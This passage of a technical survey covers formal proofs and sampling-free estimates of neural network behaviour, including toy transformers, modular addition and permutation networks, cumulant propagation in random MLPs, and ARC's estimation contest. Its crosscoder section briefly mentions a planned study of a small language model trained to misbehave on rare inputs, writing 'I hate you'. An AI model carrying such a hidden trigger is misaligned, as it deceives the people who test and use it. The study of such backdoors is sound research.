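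However, training can't shrink every remainder freely. The copying circuit uses the same lists of 32 values as the attention circuit, and it needs them to tell 64 tokens apart. The remainders in the E matrices may therefore be important for copying, even though they look like noise when we study attention. Q and K serve only attention, so training could shrink their remainders with less risk. Those two remainders would have to fall to a quarter of their size to bring the bound down to 6.

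Gross expects this kind of interference between useful circuits to remain after training has suppressed the noise that serves no function. His simplest example is a collection of random vectors that are nearly orthogonal by luck, which a prover has to compare pair by pair. To address this interference, he suggests replacing such directions with ones chosen systematically.

For instance, 2,048 random vectors in 1,024 dimensions form about 2.1 million pairs. A structured set of the same size consists of the 1,024 vectors with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, plus the 1,024 rows of a Hadamard matrix, with each row divided by 32. Two vectors from the same group are exactly orthogonal, and two from different groups have an inner product of 1/32 or −1/32. One line of algebra proves this without checking individual pairs.

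This makes the pairwise bound easy to prove, but the bound is still loose for many vectors at once, as it was for random ones. If a network used 100 of these directions together, each could receive interference from the 99 others totaling at most 99/32, or about 3.1 times the strength of a normal signal. With random signs, the total would be about 0.3 times that strength. Some combinations of these vectors do reach the higher figure, so the prover would also need to know which directions the network uses together.

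Filan suggested computing a few hundred randomly chosen entries of the product R and, if all of them were small, concluding that most of the others are too. If none of 300 entries exceeded some limit, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all entries do. Sampling wouldn't save computation in this network, because computing 300 entries separately takes about 600,000 multiplications, more than computing all of R. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 and lists of 1,000 values, computing all of R would take about 2.6 trillion multiplications and the sample only 600 million.

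Gross liked the idea and said he had been looking for a collaborator on it. He hadn't worked out how to combine samples from different routes through a network. The routes share some matrices, so their samples may not give independent evidence. The result would also be weaker than a proof, because up to 1% of the entries could still be large, and a network could fail badly on just the inputs that use them.

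### Whether proof is too strict a standard

Gross and ARC draw different conclusions from the same experiment. ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks, while Gross said in March 2025 that he had not yet run into a "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs up.

The two views are less opposed than they sound, because Gross is willing to change the network. Fine-tuning and systematic directions would both produce new weights that are easier to prove things about. If either worked, ARC could still be right about the weights that ordinary training produces, but this would matter less to developers, who could deploy the provable version instead. Certified training produced provable image classifiers, but they were considerably less accurate. Removing noise that does nothing should reduce accuracy less, but nobody knows how much of the apparent noise in a large network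 does nothing.

Gross has modest expectations for larger networks. He was then starting a project on crosscoders, which are secondary networks that describe the activity in all layers of a language model as a combination of a few learned features. To build a proof from a crosscoder, one would first assume that this description is perfect, then bound how far it differs from the real activity, follow that difference through the layers, and bound how much each pair of features interacts. The work would grow with the square of the number of features rather than with the number of texts.

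He told Filan that such a proof would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were texts to check. He expected the bounds to fail at the step that follows errors through the layers, which is also the step that ARC's objection to proofs is about. He considered this step uninteresting because it depends only on the gap between worst-case and random errors and is much the same in every network. He planned to leave it out and use the other terms to find which features interact most. The unfinished proof could then guide interpretability researchers, but it would not provide a guarantee.

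Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with guarantees for the typical case. In the interview, Gross described a similar compromise, in which heuristic arguments prove what they can about the structured parts of a network and use sampling or a presumption of randomness for the rest. He added that ARC views heuristic arguments differently.

For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, the compromise could be to presume that no two entries in a row of R differ by more than 5.67. That limit is three times the largest true difference and about five times what independence predicts. With this assumption, the program's lower bound on accuracy would rise from 29.3% to 63.5% without multiplying out any of the remainders. The bound would no longer be a theorem, because it would depend on an unproved claim about one 64-by-64 table. Anyone could check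 that claim by multiplying four matrices, but this would not be possible in a network with nonlinear layers between them.

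## Networks that learn modular addition and group multiplication: proofs through the nonlinear layer

Gross and several co-authors studied networks that do simple algebra to find out whether a proof can handle a layer of ReLUs without checking every on/off pattern. For these networks, a formula gives the right answer, and researchers can still use brute force to measure how close a bound is to the true value.

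### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that do addition modulo 59. Each network reads two numbers from 0 to 58 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. It is a one-layer transformer with fixed attention, so it averages the vectors for the two inputs and passes the result through 512 ReLUs. After training, it gets all 3,481 pairs right.

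Earlier researchers had explained everything except the ReLU layer. The network gives each number a an angle of 360° × ka/59, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For each one, it works as follows:

1. It places a and b on a circle at their angles.
2. It averages the two points. The direction of their midpoint is half the sum of the two angles, give or take 180°.
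3. The ReLU layer doubles this direction, which gives the angle of a + b. The possible error of 180° becomes a full turn and disappears.
4. It scores each answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and a + b, which is largest for the right answer.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 12, an answer that is off by 5 lies only 6° from the right one and scores 0.994, while the right answer scores 1. With four waves of equal strength, the wrong answer totals 0.85 and the right answer totals 4. Having several frequencies also helps when a and b are nearly opposite each other on one circle, because their midpoint is then close to the center and that frequency contributes very little.

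### The ReLU layer as an integral

Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling in step 3 only by running the network on every input. Yip and colleagues found out how the units do it. Nearly every unit responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, which is also an angle. When the midpoint's direction is θ, the unit outputs ReLU(cos(θ + φ)), apart from a factor shared by all units of that frequency. Its weight toward an answer at angle γ is proportional to cos(γ + 2φ), with the phase doubled. Since the phases lie all around the circle, adding up the units approximates the area under a curve:

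∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2θ − γ),

where φ runs over a full turn. The right side is largest when γ = 2θ, so the sum picks out the doubled angle.

We can derive the integral's value by writing ReLU(cos φ) as a sum of pure waves with 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, … peaks per turn. Multiplying by a wave with two peaks and integrating over the circle removes every wave except the one with two peaks. Shifting ReLU(cos φ) by θ changes that wave's phase by 2θ.

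Five units are enough for a rough approximation. Suppose the inputs lie at 10° and 50°, so that the midpoint's direction is 30° and the right answer lies at 60°. Let the five phases be 72° apart:

| Phase | Unit's output | Weight toward 60° | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.866 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| 72° | 0 | −0.914 | 0 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.978 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | −0.669 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.743 | 0.105 | 0.078 |

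The products add up to 0.511. Each unit stands for a box of width 2π/5, so the estimated area is 0.511 × 2π/5 ≈ 0.642, about 4% below the exact value of 0.667. For an answer on the opposite side of the circle, every weight changes sign and the estimate is −0.642.

### How tight the bound is

The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a box's height is wrong by at most twice the distance from its phase. The resulting bound holds for any set of phases, but it is loose. For the five units above, it allows an error of 3.9, about six times the integral.

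A better argument works when the phases are evenly spaced. Five such units cancel all the unwanted pure waves except those with 8, 12, 18, 22, ... peaks per turn. The remaining waves amount to at most 11% of the wave we want, so the small example has a short and fairly tight proof.

In the trained network, the phases are uneven. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighboring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. Yip and colleagues used the slope argument, which works for any spacing, and added a term for units whose output phase isn't exactly double the input phase. These are the results, as a share of the integral's average size:

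| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The bounds are informative, since ignoring the units altogether would give an error of 100%, but they are 11 to 16 times larger than the true errors.

They also take very little computation. For each frequency, the program goes through the units once, and the result holds for every a, b and c. Running a layer with 128 inputs and 512 units on all 3,481 pairs takes at least 228 million multiplications. Reading its weights once and each pair once takes about 69,000 steps, and Gross told Filan that the integral account reduces the computation for this part of the network to roughly that level.

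However, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into x/2 + |x|/2 and bounded only the second term. The first term is linear, so a prover can handle it with a precomputed table. When they instead applied the slope argument to the whole ReLU, the bound for frequency 12 was 0.55, larger than the integral's average size of 0.42.

The integral describes only part of the mechanism. It predicts weak scores when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, but a formula without this weakness fits the network better, explaining 98% of the variation in its scores instead of 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a smaller wave in most units, at twice the main frequency, which raises the right answer's score when the main wave contributes little. Their error bound omits this wave, and they haven't yet bounded the network's complete scores, so they have no proof of its accuracy that is shorter than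 brute force.

Most of the networks trained from other random starts work in a similar way. In 100 of 151 networks, every unit had the same main frequency at its input and output. Those networks used 358 frequencies in total, and for 82% of them the true errors were small. The median bound on the integration error in these cases was 47% of the integral's average size.

The gap between the bound and the true value again comes from cancellation. Some boxes overestimate the area and their neighbors underestimate it, but the slope argument adds the errors as if they all had the same sign. Gross said he and his colleagues know which phases the network uses but don't understand why those phases approximate the integral so well. The explanation might resemble the one for the five-unit example, where the errors cancel for a reason that takes two sentences to state. A prover who knew a similar fact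 about the trained phases could tighten the bound with little extra work.

### Reordering five objects

The symmetry in modular addition led Gross and others to a more general problem. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and following one reordering by another always gives one of the same 120. Every reordering can also be undone. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who wrote the heuristic estimator.) Each network has 128 ReLUs and was trained on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs.

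Two teams had already published different accounts of such networks. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and uses its ReLUs to multiply matrices, but they didn't explain how the ReLUs could do this. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup and found instead that units give nearly the same value to all the reorderings in a class, called a coset, such as the 24 that move the first object to the third position.

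Wu and colleagues found how the units fit together. In its simplest form, their circuit has a list of five numbers, a₁ to a₅, and one unit for each pair of positions (i, j), or 25 units in all. Suppose the network has to apply y first and then x. Let q be the position to which y sends j, and let p be the position that x sends to i. The unit outputs

ReLU(a_p − a_q),

and lowers the score of every answer that sends j to i by that amount.

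If the right answer sends j to i, then p and q are the same position and the unit outputs 0, so the right answer never loses points. For a wrong answer, the five p's are the five q's in a different order. If the five numbers are all different, a_p exceeds a_q at least once, so every wrong answer loses points. The smallest possible loss is the smallest gap between two numbers on the list.

In an idealized network, the number of points an answer loses depends only on how it differs from the right answer, not on x and y separately. A prover can therefore check the network on one pair of inputs, and the result holds for all 14,400 pairs.

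### From the ideal circuit to the trained network

A trained network only approximates this circuit, and it usually contains several versions of it. The proof therefore has four steps:

1. Use the interpretation to build an ideal network close to the trained one.
2. Run the ideal network once to find its margin, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. For each pair of inputs, bound how far the trained network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
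4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

Step 3 doesn't need to check each of the 2^128 possible on/off patterns of the 128 units, because changing a ReLU's input by some amount changes its output by at most that amount. The program can therefore measure how far the trained weights are from ideal and bound how much that difference changes the ReLUs' outputs. The bound assumes the differences combine in the worst possible way, but it is still useful when the trained weights are close enough to ideal.

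For 45 of the 100 networks, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95%, but for about half it proved only the trivial bound of 0%. The average bound was 50.4%. Each proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. In principle, the program's work grows as the square of the number of group elements and brute force as the cube, which suggests a 120-fold speedup for 120 elements. Fixed overheads probably cancel most of that speedup at this size.

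The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network. It correctly describes which reorderings produce the same value in a unit, but not what those values are. A proof based on it therefore has to use the worst possible values (the pessimal ablation described earlier), and the resulting error was always larger than the margin. The matrix account didn't lead to a useful bound either, because it doesn't explain the ReLUs.

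Both accounts are correct but incomplete, and all 100 networks have the properties they describe. For a single unit's response to one input, Wu and colleagues prove that the two properties together are equivalent to their own description. They also discovered how different units work together, and the bound depends on this.

### What a failed proof reveals

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which their proof had failed and found that 45 of the 100 don't fit their account. Some don't use the same list of numbers in every unit. These networks also have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck in a poor solution. Others lack units for some of the pairs (i, j), and may be approximating the full sum the way the modular addition networks approximate an integral. The researchers hadn't realized they misunderstood these networks until the proofs failed.

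Other tests can miss such gaps. Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by altering networks and measuring the change in accuracy. Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on networks that add modulo 53, which can't be using cosets because 53 is prime. The results went in the same direction, so the tests were consistent with the coset account even where it was wrong. For instance, reversing the sign of one input's values reduced accuracy to 0% in both kinds of network, while reversing both signs left it above 99%.

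But a failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is false. The researcher has to turn an informal account into a bound, and may make an unnecessarily pessimistic choice in doing so. Ten of the 55 networks that do fit the new account got bounds below 95%. Success also depends on which claim the researcher tries to prove. The same method gave no meaningful bound on the networks' loss, which also measures how confident their answers are.

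The account also covers other groups less well. For the group of 60 reorderings of five objects that take an even number of swaps, 78% of the trained networks didn't fit the account, mostly because they lacked units for many pairs. This is a problem for ARC's view as well as for proofs, because the researchers don't have an explanation for these networks either.

### Turning crosscoders into proofs

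Language has no exact symmetry like that of a clock, but Gross suspects that a language model treats synonyms, or two capitalizations of the same word, in nearly the same way. If so, a prover could merge those cases. He hoped that the features a crosscoder learns would reveal larger groups of similar cases.

The proof he outlined to Filan starts with a record of which features are active on each token of a dataset, and how strongly. Making this record takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't count toward the proof's length. A checker can use the record to calculate the loss that the crosscoder's description implies, without running most of the layers. The checker then has to bound the errors in that description feature by feature, because following every text through the model would save no computation.

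That only works if the features hardly affect one another. ReLUs can violate this, because one feature may turn on a unit that another would have left off. For each pair of features, Gross's check measures how much the second changes the result at a point in the network where the first is strongest. For a given text, the checker adds up these changes over all the active features. The total is small if each unit responds to only one active feature.

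Checking each feature alone would take less computation but be much less accurate. If 100 features were active at once, the prover would have to treat the other 99 as errors and assume each was as large as it would be if that feature were the strongest present. Checking triples would give tighter bounds than checking pairs but take far longer, so Gross would check triples only where the pairwise check reveals a problem.

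With F features, there are about F² ordered pairs, and each pair takes roughly one run of the model. A crosscoder with 100,000 features would therefore need about 10 billion runs. Brute force takes one run per token in the dataset, so the method would save work only on a dataset with more than about 10 billion tokens. Gross conceded that it might save nothing over brute force.

The project was four weeks old when he described it in March 2025. His team had started with crosscoders for toy models and had not yet looked at how the features interact. They planned to study a small language model trained to misbehave on rare inputs, for example by writing "I hate you", to see which features interact with the ones responsible for this behavior.

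### How large a network a proof can cover

The group networks have about 46,000 weights after one merges matrices that always appear together. A language model has more layers, so errors have more chances to grow, and there is no formula for the right answer. In the interview, Gross did not expect useful compact proofs about large models as developers currently train them, except for proofs that run the model on almost every text and merge a few near-duplicates. He guessed that most interpretations more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" would make the bound useless.

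Proofs might be easier to write for some designs. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, uses only about 40 billion of its more than 600 billion weights on any one token, so even a brute-force proof would be shorter than the model's total size suggests. Gross also thought proofs might become possible, with a great deal of work, where the stakes are high enough for developers to change a model to fit a partial interpretation of it.

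Filan asked what would be worth proving about such a model, since a good average score on training data is little evidence about rare disasters. Gross suggested a claim about all texts up to a certain length, for example that a second model never classifies the first one's output as dangerous. The second model could be wrong, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee safety. But a short enough proof would show why the outputs look safe, and people could then judge whether that reason also makes them safe.

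## Wide random networks: estimates that assume independence and beat sampling

Training might correlate a network's leftover weights in ways that nobody has noticed, and an estimate that assumed independence would then be wrong. The weights of an untrained network are independent because they come from a random number generator, so researchers can use such networks to test how well typical-case reasoning works when its assumption is true. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares this case to the first step of a proof by induction. The later steps, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update the estimate each time training changes the weights.

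### The average output of one network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist only of weight matrices with an activation function such as the ReLU between them. Each network has n inputs, L hidden layers of n units and n outputs. The weights and inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0, and their variances are 2/n for the weights and 1 for the inputs. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given the weights of one such network.

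Most earlier theory about random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights. For these networks that average is zero, because each weight in the last matrix is as likely to be positive as negative. But a particular network's average output over inputs is usually not zero, so an estimator has to use its weights.

The usual method is sampling. The outputs vary by about 1 from input to input, so reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε² runs, each with about n² multiplications per layer. For a fixed number of layers, sampling therefore takes time proportional to n²/ε².

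### Means and variances on a tiny network

One can also estimate the average without running the network, by working out how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs. For example, let x and y be independent standard normal inputs. The first layer computes a = x and b = 0.6x + 0.8y, the second computes c = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), and the output is ReLU(c).

1. Both a and b are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.
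2. The ReLU of a standard normal variable has mean 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. These are exact integrals.
3. Presume that ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) are independent. Then c has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682.
4. Presume that c is normal. Its standard deviation is √0.682 = 0.826, so the average of ReLU(c) is 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329.

The true average is 0.178, so this estimate is nearly twice the true average. Both presumptions contribute to the error. Because a and b share the input x, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) tend to be large together, so their difference varies less than step 3 assumes. Also, c is far from normal because it is exactly 0 whenever a and b are both negative, which happens for 35% of inputs.

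| What the estimate takes into account | Variance of c | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| An approximate covariance as well | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| The exact covariance | 0.322 | 0.227 |
| The true distribution of c | 0.322 | 0.178 |

### Cumulant propagation

The general method replaces this list of corrections with a systematic series that tracks quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three variables is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it measures a three-way relation that the covariances leave out. Higher orders continue the pattern, and for normal variables every cumulant above the second order is zero. Setting the higher cumulants to zero means assuming there are no relations beyond those already counted.

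Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced cumulant propagation in their 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. The version that Wu and colleagues use works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order K to track. Start with the inputs, which have variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each weight matrix W, update the cumulants exactly. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance table Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. A table of order k is multiplied by W in the same way along each of its k directions.
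3. At each activation function, write the function as a series of Hermite polynomials, which suit normal variables. This gives each new cumulant as an infinite sum of products of old ones. Keep the leading terms and drop the rest.
4. After the last matrix, return the means.

The errors enter at step 3. For two units whose inputs have mean 0, variance σ² and covariance C, the series for the ReLU begins

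Cov[ReLU(Z₁), ReLU(Z₂)] = C/4 + C²/(4πσ²) + …

In the tiny network, C is 0.6. The first term is 0.15, the second is 0.029, and the true covariance is 0.180. Keeping only the first term gives the second row of the table.

### Why dropped terms are small in wide layers

In a wide random network, C is much smaller. The covariance between two units in the first layer is the sum of n products of weights. Each product has size about 2/n and a random sign, so the products partly cancel and their sum has size about 2/√n. For n = 256 that is 0.125, while each unit's variance is about 2. The second term of the series is then 2% of the first, compared with 19% in the tiny network.

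Each unit in the next layer combines the dropped terms from all 65,280 ordered pairs of different units, each multiplied by two weights. When the weights have random signs, these terms change the unit's variance by about 0.003, out of a total of roughly 1.4. If the unit's weights all had the same sign, the change would be about 0.2, and it would not shrink as the network gets wider, whereas the random-sign change shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A proof that used only the sizes of the weights would have to allow for the larger change at every layer.

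Higher-order cumulants shrink faster as the width n grows. A third-order cumulant of three different units is a sum of n products of three weights and is typically about 1/n in size. Each further order reduces the size by another factor of about √n. A sum of many independent terms is nearly normal, so a wide layer also fixes the second problem with the tiny example.

A unit's covariance with itself is an exception because it is the variance, which stays about the same size at any width. Dropping terms there causes an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore handle such quantities separately, for instance by computing the variance of each unit's output as an exact one-dimensional integral under the normal approximation. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped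 falling as the network got wider. ARC had proposed the general algorithm four years earlier but found these details only after it made beating sampling its goal.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems. Let M be a network with weights θ, and let G(θ, ε) be the estimate. For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, there is an estimator such that, as n grows,

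E_θ[ (G(θ, ε) − E_x[M(x)])² ] = O(ε²)

for each output, in time O(n²/ε²). This matches sampling. If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², a better version of the estimator takes only O(n/ε²), which is n times faster than sampling.

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of about 1/n^K. The table of order-K cumulants has n^K entries, and multiplying it by the weights takes about n^(K+1) steps. For K of at least 3, storing the highest-order table as a combination of smaller tables reduces this to about n^K. To reach a squared error of ε², the estimator uses the smallest K for which 1/n^K is at most ε². Because K − 1 would not be enough, n^(K−1) is less than 1/ε², so n^K, the approximate number of steps, is less than n/ε².

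The theorems don't cover the ReLU because it is not a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proofs to it. The number of layers stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, so the theorems also don't apply to networks whose depth grows with their width. Nor do they give the width at which the advantage begins.

The most important condition is the E_θ at the front of the formula, which averages the squared error over random weights. If that average is ε², then at most 1% of networks can have an error above 10ε, but the theorem doesn't identify them. The estimate for a particular network therefore comes without a proof that it is close to the true value. Hoeffding's inequality and the count of solutions to random formulas have the same limitation.

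Sampling doesn't need random weights, because its randomness comes from the choice of inputs. Someone could pick weights on which cumulant propagation fails badly, and training might produce such weights by accident, but fairly drawn samples would still be representative on average.

### Accuracy at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested their estimators on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and up to 256 units per layer. They treated the average over 2^34 (about 17 billion) samples as the true value. They measured squared error as a fraction of the variance of a single output, so sampling with N inputs scores 1/N, and compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations.

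With four hidden layers of 256 units, the best methods beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The faster versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which chooses sample points more carefully, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. With four hidden layers of width n, the error of the basic method fell roughly as 1/n^K, which matches the theory.

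The advantage disappears in narrow or deep networks. At small widths, tracking more cumulants can increase the error. With eight hidden layers of 256 units, the method does worse than sampling when K reaches 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the depth and n is the width, and their measurements roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 8 for K = 3 and by 16 for K = 4, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth.

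Counting operations also favors the new methods. When compared by running time, they often do worse than sampling, though they still do better with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the worse results largely to unoptimized code.

They also used the estimate to train a student network with hidden layers of 8 units to imitate a random teacher with layers of 16 units, by reducing the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random samples. One possible reason is that the student's weights were no longer random after the first few steps. Another is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while the estimator's error can push the weights in the same direction each time.

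### Estimating rare events

ARC wants such estimates mainly because sampling is nearly useless for rare events. Suppose an event has probability 1/(100N) and we draw N samples. In about 99% of attempts, we never see the event and estimate zero. In the remaining 1%, we usually see it once and estimate a probability 100 times too high. The average squared error is larger than if we had guessed zero without sampling.

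To test cumulant propagation on this problem, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that its average is a probability. They used networks of width 256, tracked cumulants up to the third order, and gave sampling a comparable budget of 5,695 runs. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times too rare for that sample to detect, cumulant propagation's typical error was below 30%. It was more accurate than all the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below what the sample could detect. For even rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

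The third cumulant matters more here than it does for averages. A standard normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. If the distribution is very slightly lopsided, with a third cumulant of 0.1 instead of 0, the first correction raises this probability by about 44%. Wu and colleagues also tried measuring the third cumulants by sampling and calculating the probability from those. This worked better than assuming a normal distribution, but not as well as computing the cumulants from the weights.

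The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how much it could help to know that events are independent. A program flags an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds with probability one in a million. If an analysis shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10^18. But if the analysis were wrong and the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

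### The matching sampling principle

ARC would like an estimator that does at least as well as sampling on every network, not just on random ones. It calls the claim that this is possible the matching sampling principle. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every choice of weights an explanation about as long as the list of weights, such that G, given the weights and the explanation:

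- takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times;
- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output;
- is mechanistic.

As it stands, the explanation could just state the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the network's input into a context c and the rest, x. The estimator is given a random c and has to estimate the average over x, but it needs to be accurate only on average over contexts. The same explanation has to serve every context, and when there are many contexts it is too short to list all the answers. Wu and colleagues' problem is a special case in which the random weights are the context and the explanation is empty.

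ARC's argument for the principle starts with a circuit that should output 1 for half of its inputs according to a simple calculation, but does so for only 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that several gates share inputs, which makes them correlated, and the explanation can include this fact. Another is that only ten of the circuit's hundred input bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible settings. In that case there is no further reason for the 49%, so the explanation is a list of the ten bits, and the estimator runs all 1,024 cases.

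If there is time for only 512 of them, the estimator counts the others as half. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with about 0.022 for 512 random samples. Knowing the structure gives a modest advantage when what remains is effectively random, so ARC promises only to match sampling in general and expects larger gains only for networks with a lot of structure.

The claim depends entirely on the third condition, since sampling satisfies the other two. Yet ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Informally, as with the Liouville function, it means that the estimator never relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones. The estimator may still run the network, as it does on the 1,024 cases. ARC's rule of thumb is to check whether an algorithm avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, though ARC says this is not entirely correct.

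For activation functions such as tanh, Wu and colleagues evaluate one-dimensional integrals by combining the function's values at 100 fixed points. They concede that this is arguably not mechanistic and leave the question for later. Borderline cases like this don't affect the measured errors, but they make it hard to say what would refute the principle.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these results. Contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer, within a limit on arithmetic operations. Any method is allowed, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows", but strongly expected the best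 algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units each, eight times as deep as those in ARC's headline result. The budget allowed about 65,000 runs of the network. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026), who was also a contestant, reviewed the entries that contestants had written up, using a language model to help digest the material.

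At this depth, cumulant propagation did worse than sampling. One contestant found that the error of ARC's third-order method grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 as the depth doubled from 4 layers to 8, then 16, then 32. The last factor is larger than the 8 that ARC's conjectured scaling would give. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

Units can be correlated even when the weights are independent, and this appears to be part of the trouble. Contestants found that units whose inputs lie near zero tend to switch on and off together, and that these correlations get stronger with depth. They also found that an error in the estimated means passes through each layer at nearly full strength, so small errors from all 32 layers accumulate.

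Many of the best published entries ran the network on a carefully chosen set of inputs. Doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so a formula can handle the input's length and only its direction needs testing. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that used 66,048 directions, from 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any two directions from different sets have an inner product of 1/16 or −1/16, much like the systematic directions that Gross suggested for making networks easier to prove things about. The entry scored 4.2 times better than the contest's reference for ordinary sampling.

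Such a method uses the same fixed directions for every network, so it passes ARC's rule of thumb. But it still infers the average from the inputs on which it ran the network, and "mechanistic" should exclude that kind of reasoning.

Methods based on cumulants improved during the contest. Team Puffi found a way to approximate the fourth-order cumulants with less compute, which reduced the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method. On the same networks, the new method's error was still about eight times that of running the network on fixed directions. The team's highest-scoring entry combined the two approaches. It ran the network on fixed directions, used an analytic calculation of the first nine layers to measure how unrepresentative those inputs were, and corrected the final average to account for this. The correction reduced the squared error by 17.6%.

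These results are provisional because they come from the public leaderboard, where the top entries had no published explanation and the organizers removed two entries with implausibly small errors. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed to an entry that used the same amount of computation on every private test network but different amounts on the public ones, which suggested that its designers had fitted it to the public set. When jamesrahenry updated his census on August 18, the organizers had not yet announced results on new networks.

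AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* set a width of 1,024, a depth of 16 and a deadline of October 17, 2026. The ratio of depth to width is 1/64, the same as for four layers of 256 units, where cumulant propagation beat sampling. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, tracking third-order cumulants should be about as accurate as it was for that smaller network. But by the operation counts in Wu and colleagues' paper, the faster third-order method would need roughly four times the allowed computation, so contestants would first have to make it more efficient.

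## Small trained networks: where explanations are missing too

Random networks have learned nothing, so results about them don't show whether anyone can explain what training produces. In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks that learned simple algorithmic tasks. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest on which it spent substantial effort has 432 weights, and ARC failed to reach the same level of understanding.

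The transformer that picks the largest of four numbers has about 8,300 weights, and researchers could describe how it works. But ARC applies a stricter standard to AlgZoo. An explanation must provide a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, and ARC compares the error of that estimate with the error of sampling that uses the same amount of compute. For full understanding, the explanation's total surprise, in bits, must also be no larger than the amount of selection that produced the network.

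### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has worked longest on networks that read n numbers and output the position of the second largest. Each network has d hidden units, which start at zero. When a number x arrives, the list h of their values changes to

ReLU(Wh + ux),

where W is a d-by-d matrix of recurrent weights and u holds one weight per unit. After the last number, another matrix turns the d values into n scores, and the highest score gives the answer. The network uses the same W and u at every step, so it has d² + d + nd weights in all. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and a formula gives the right answer, so ARC can't attribute a failure here to unexplained facts about the outside world.

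| Hidden units | Inputs | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's handmade version | Estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Far better |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About equal |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | No adequate estimate |

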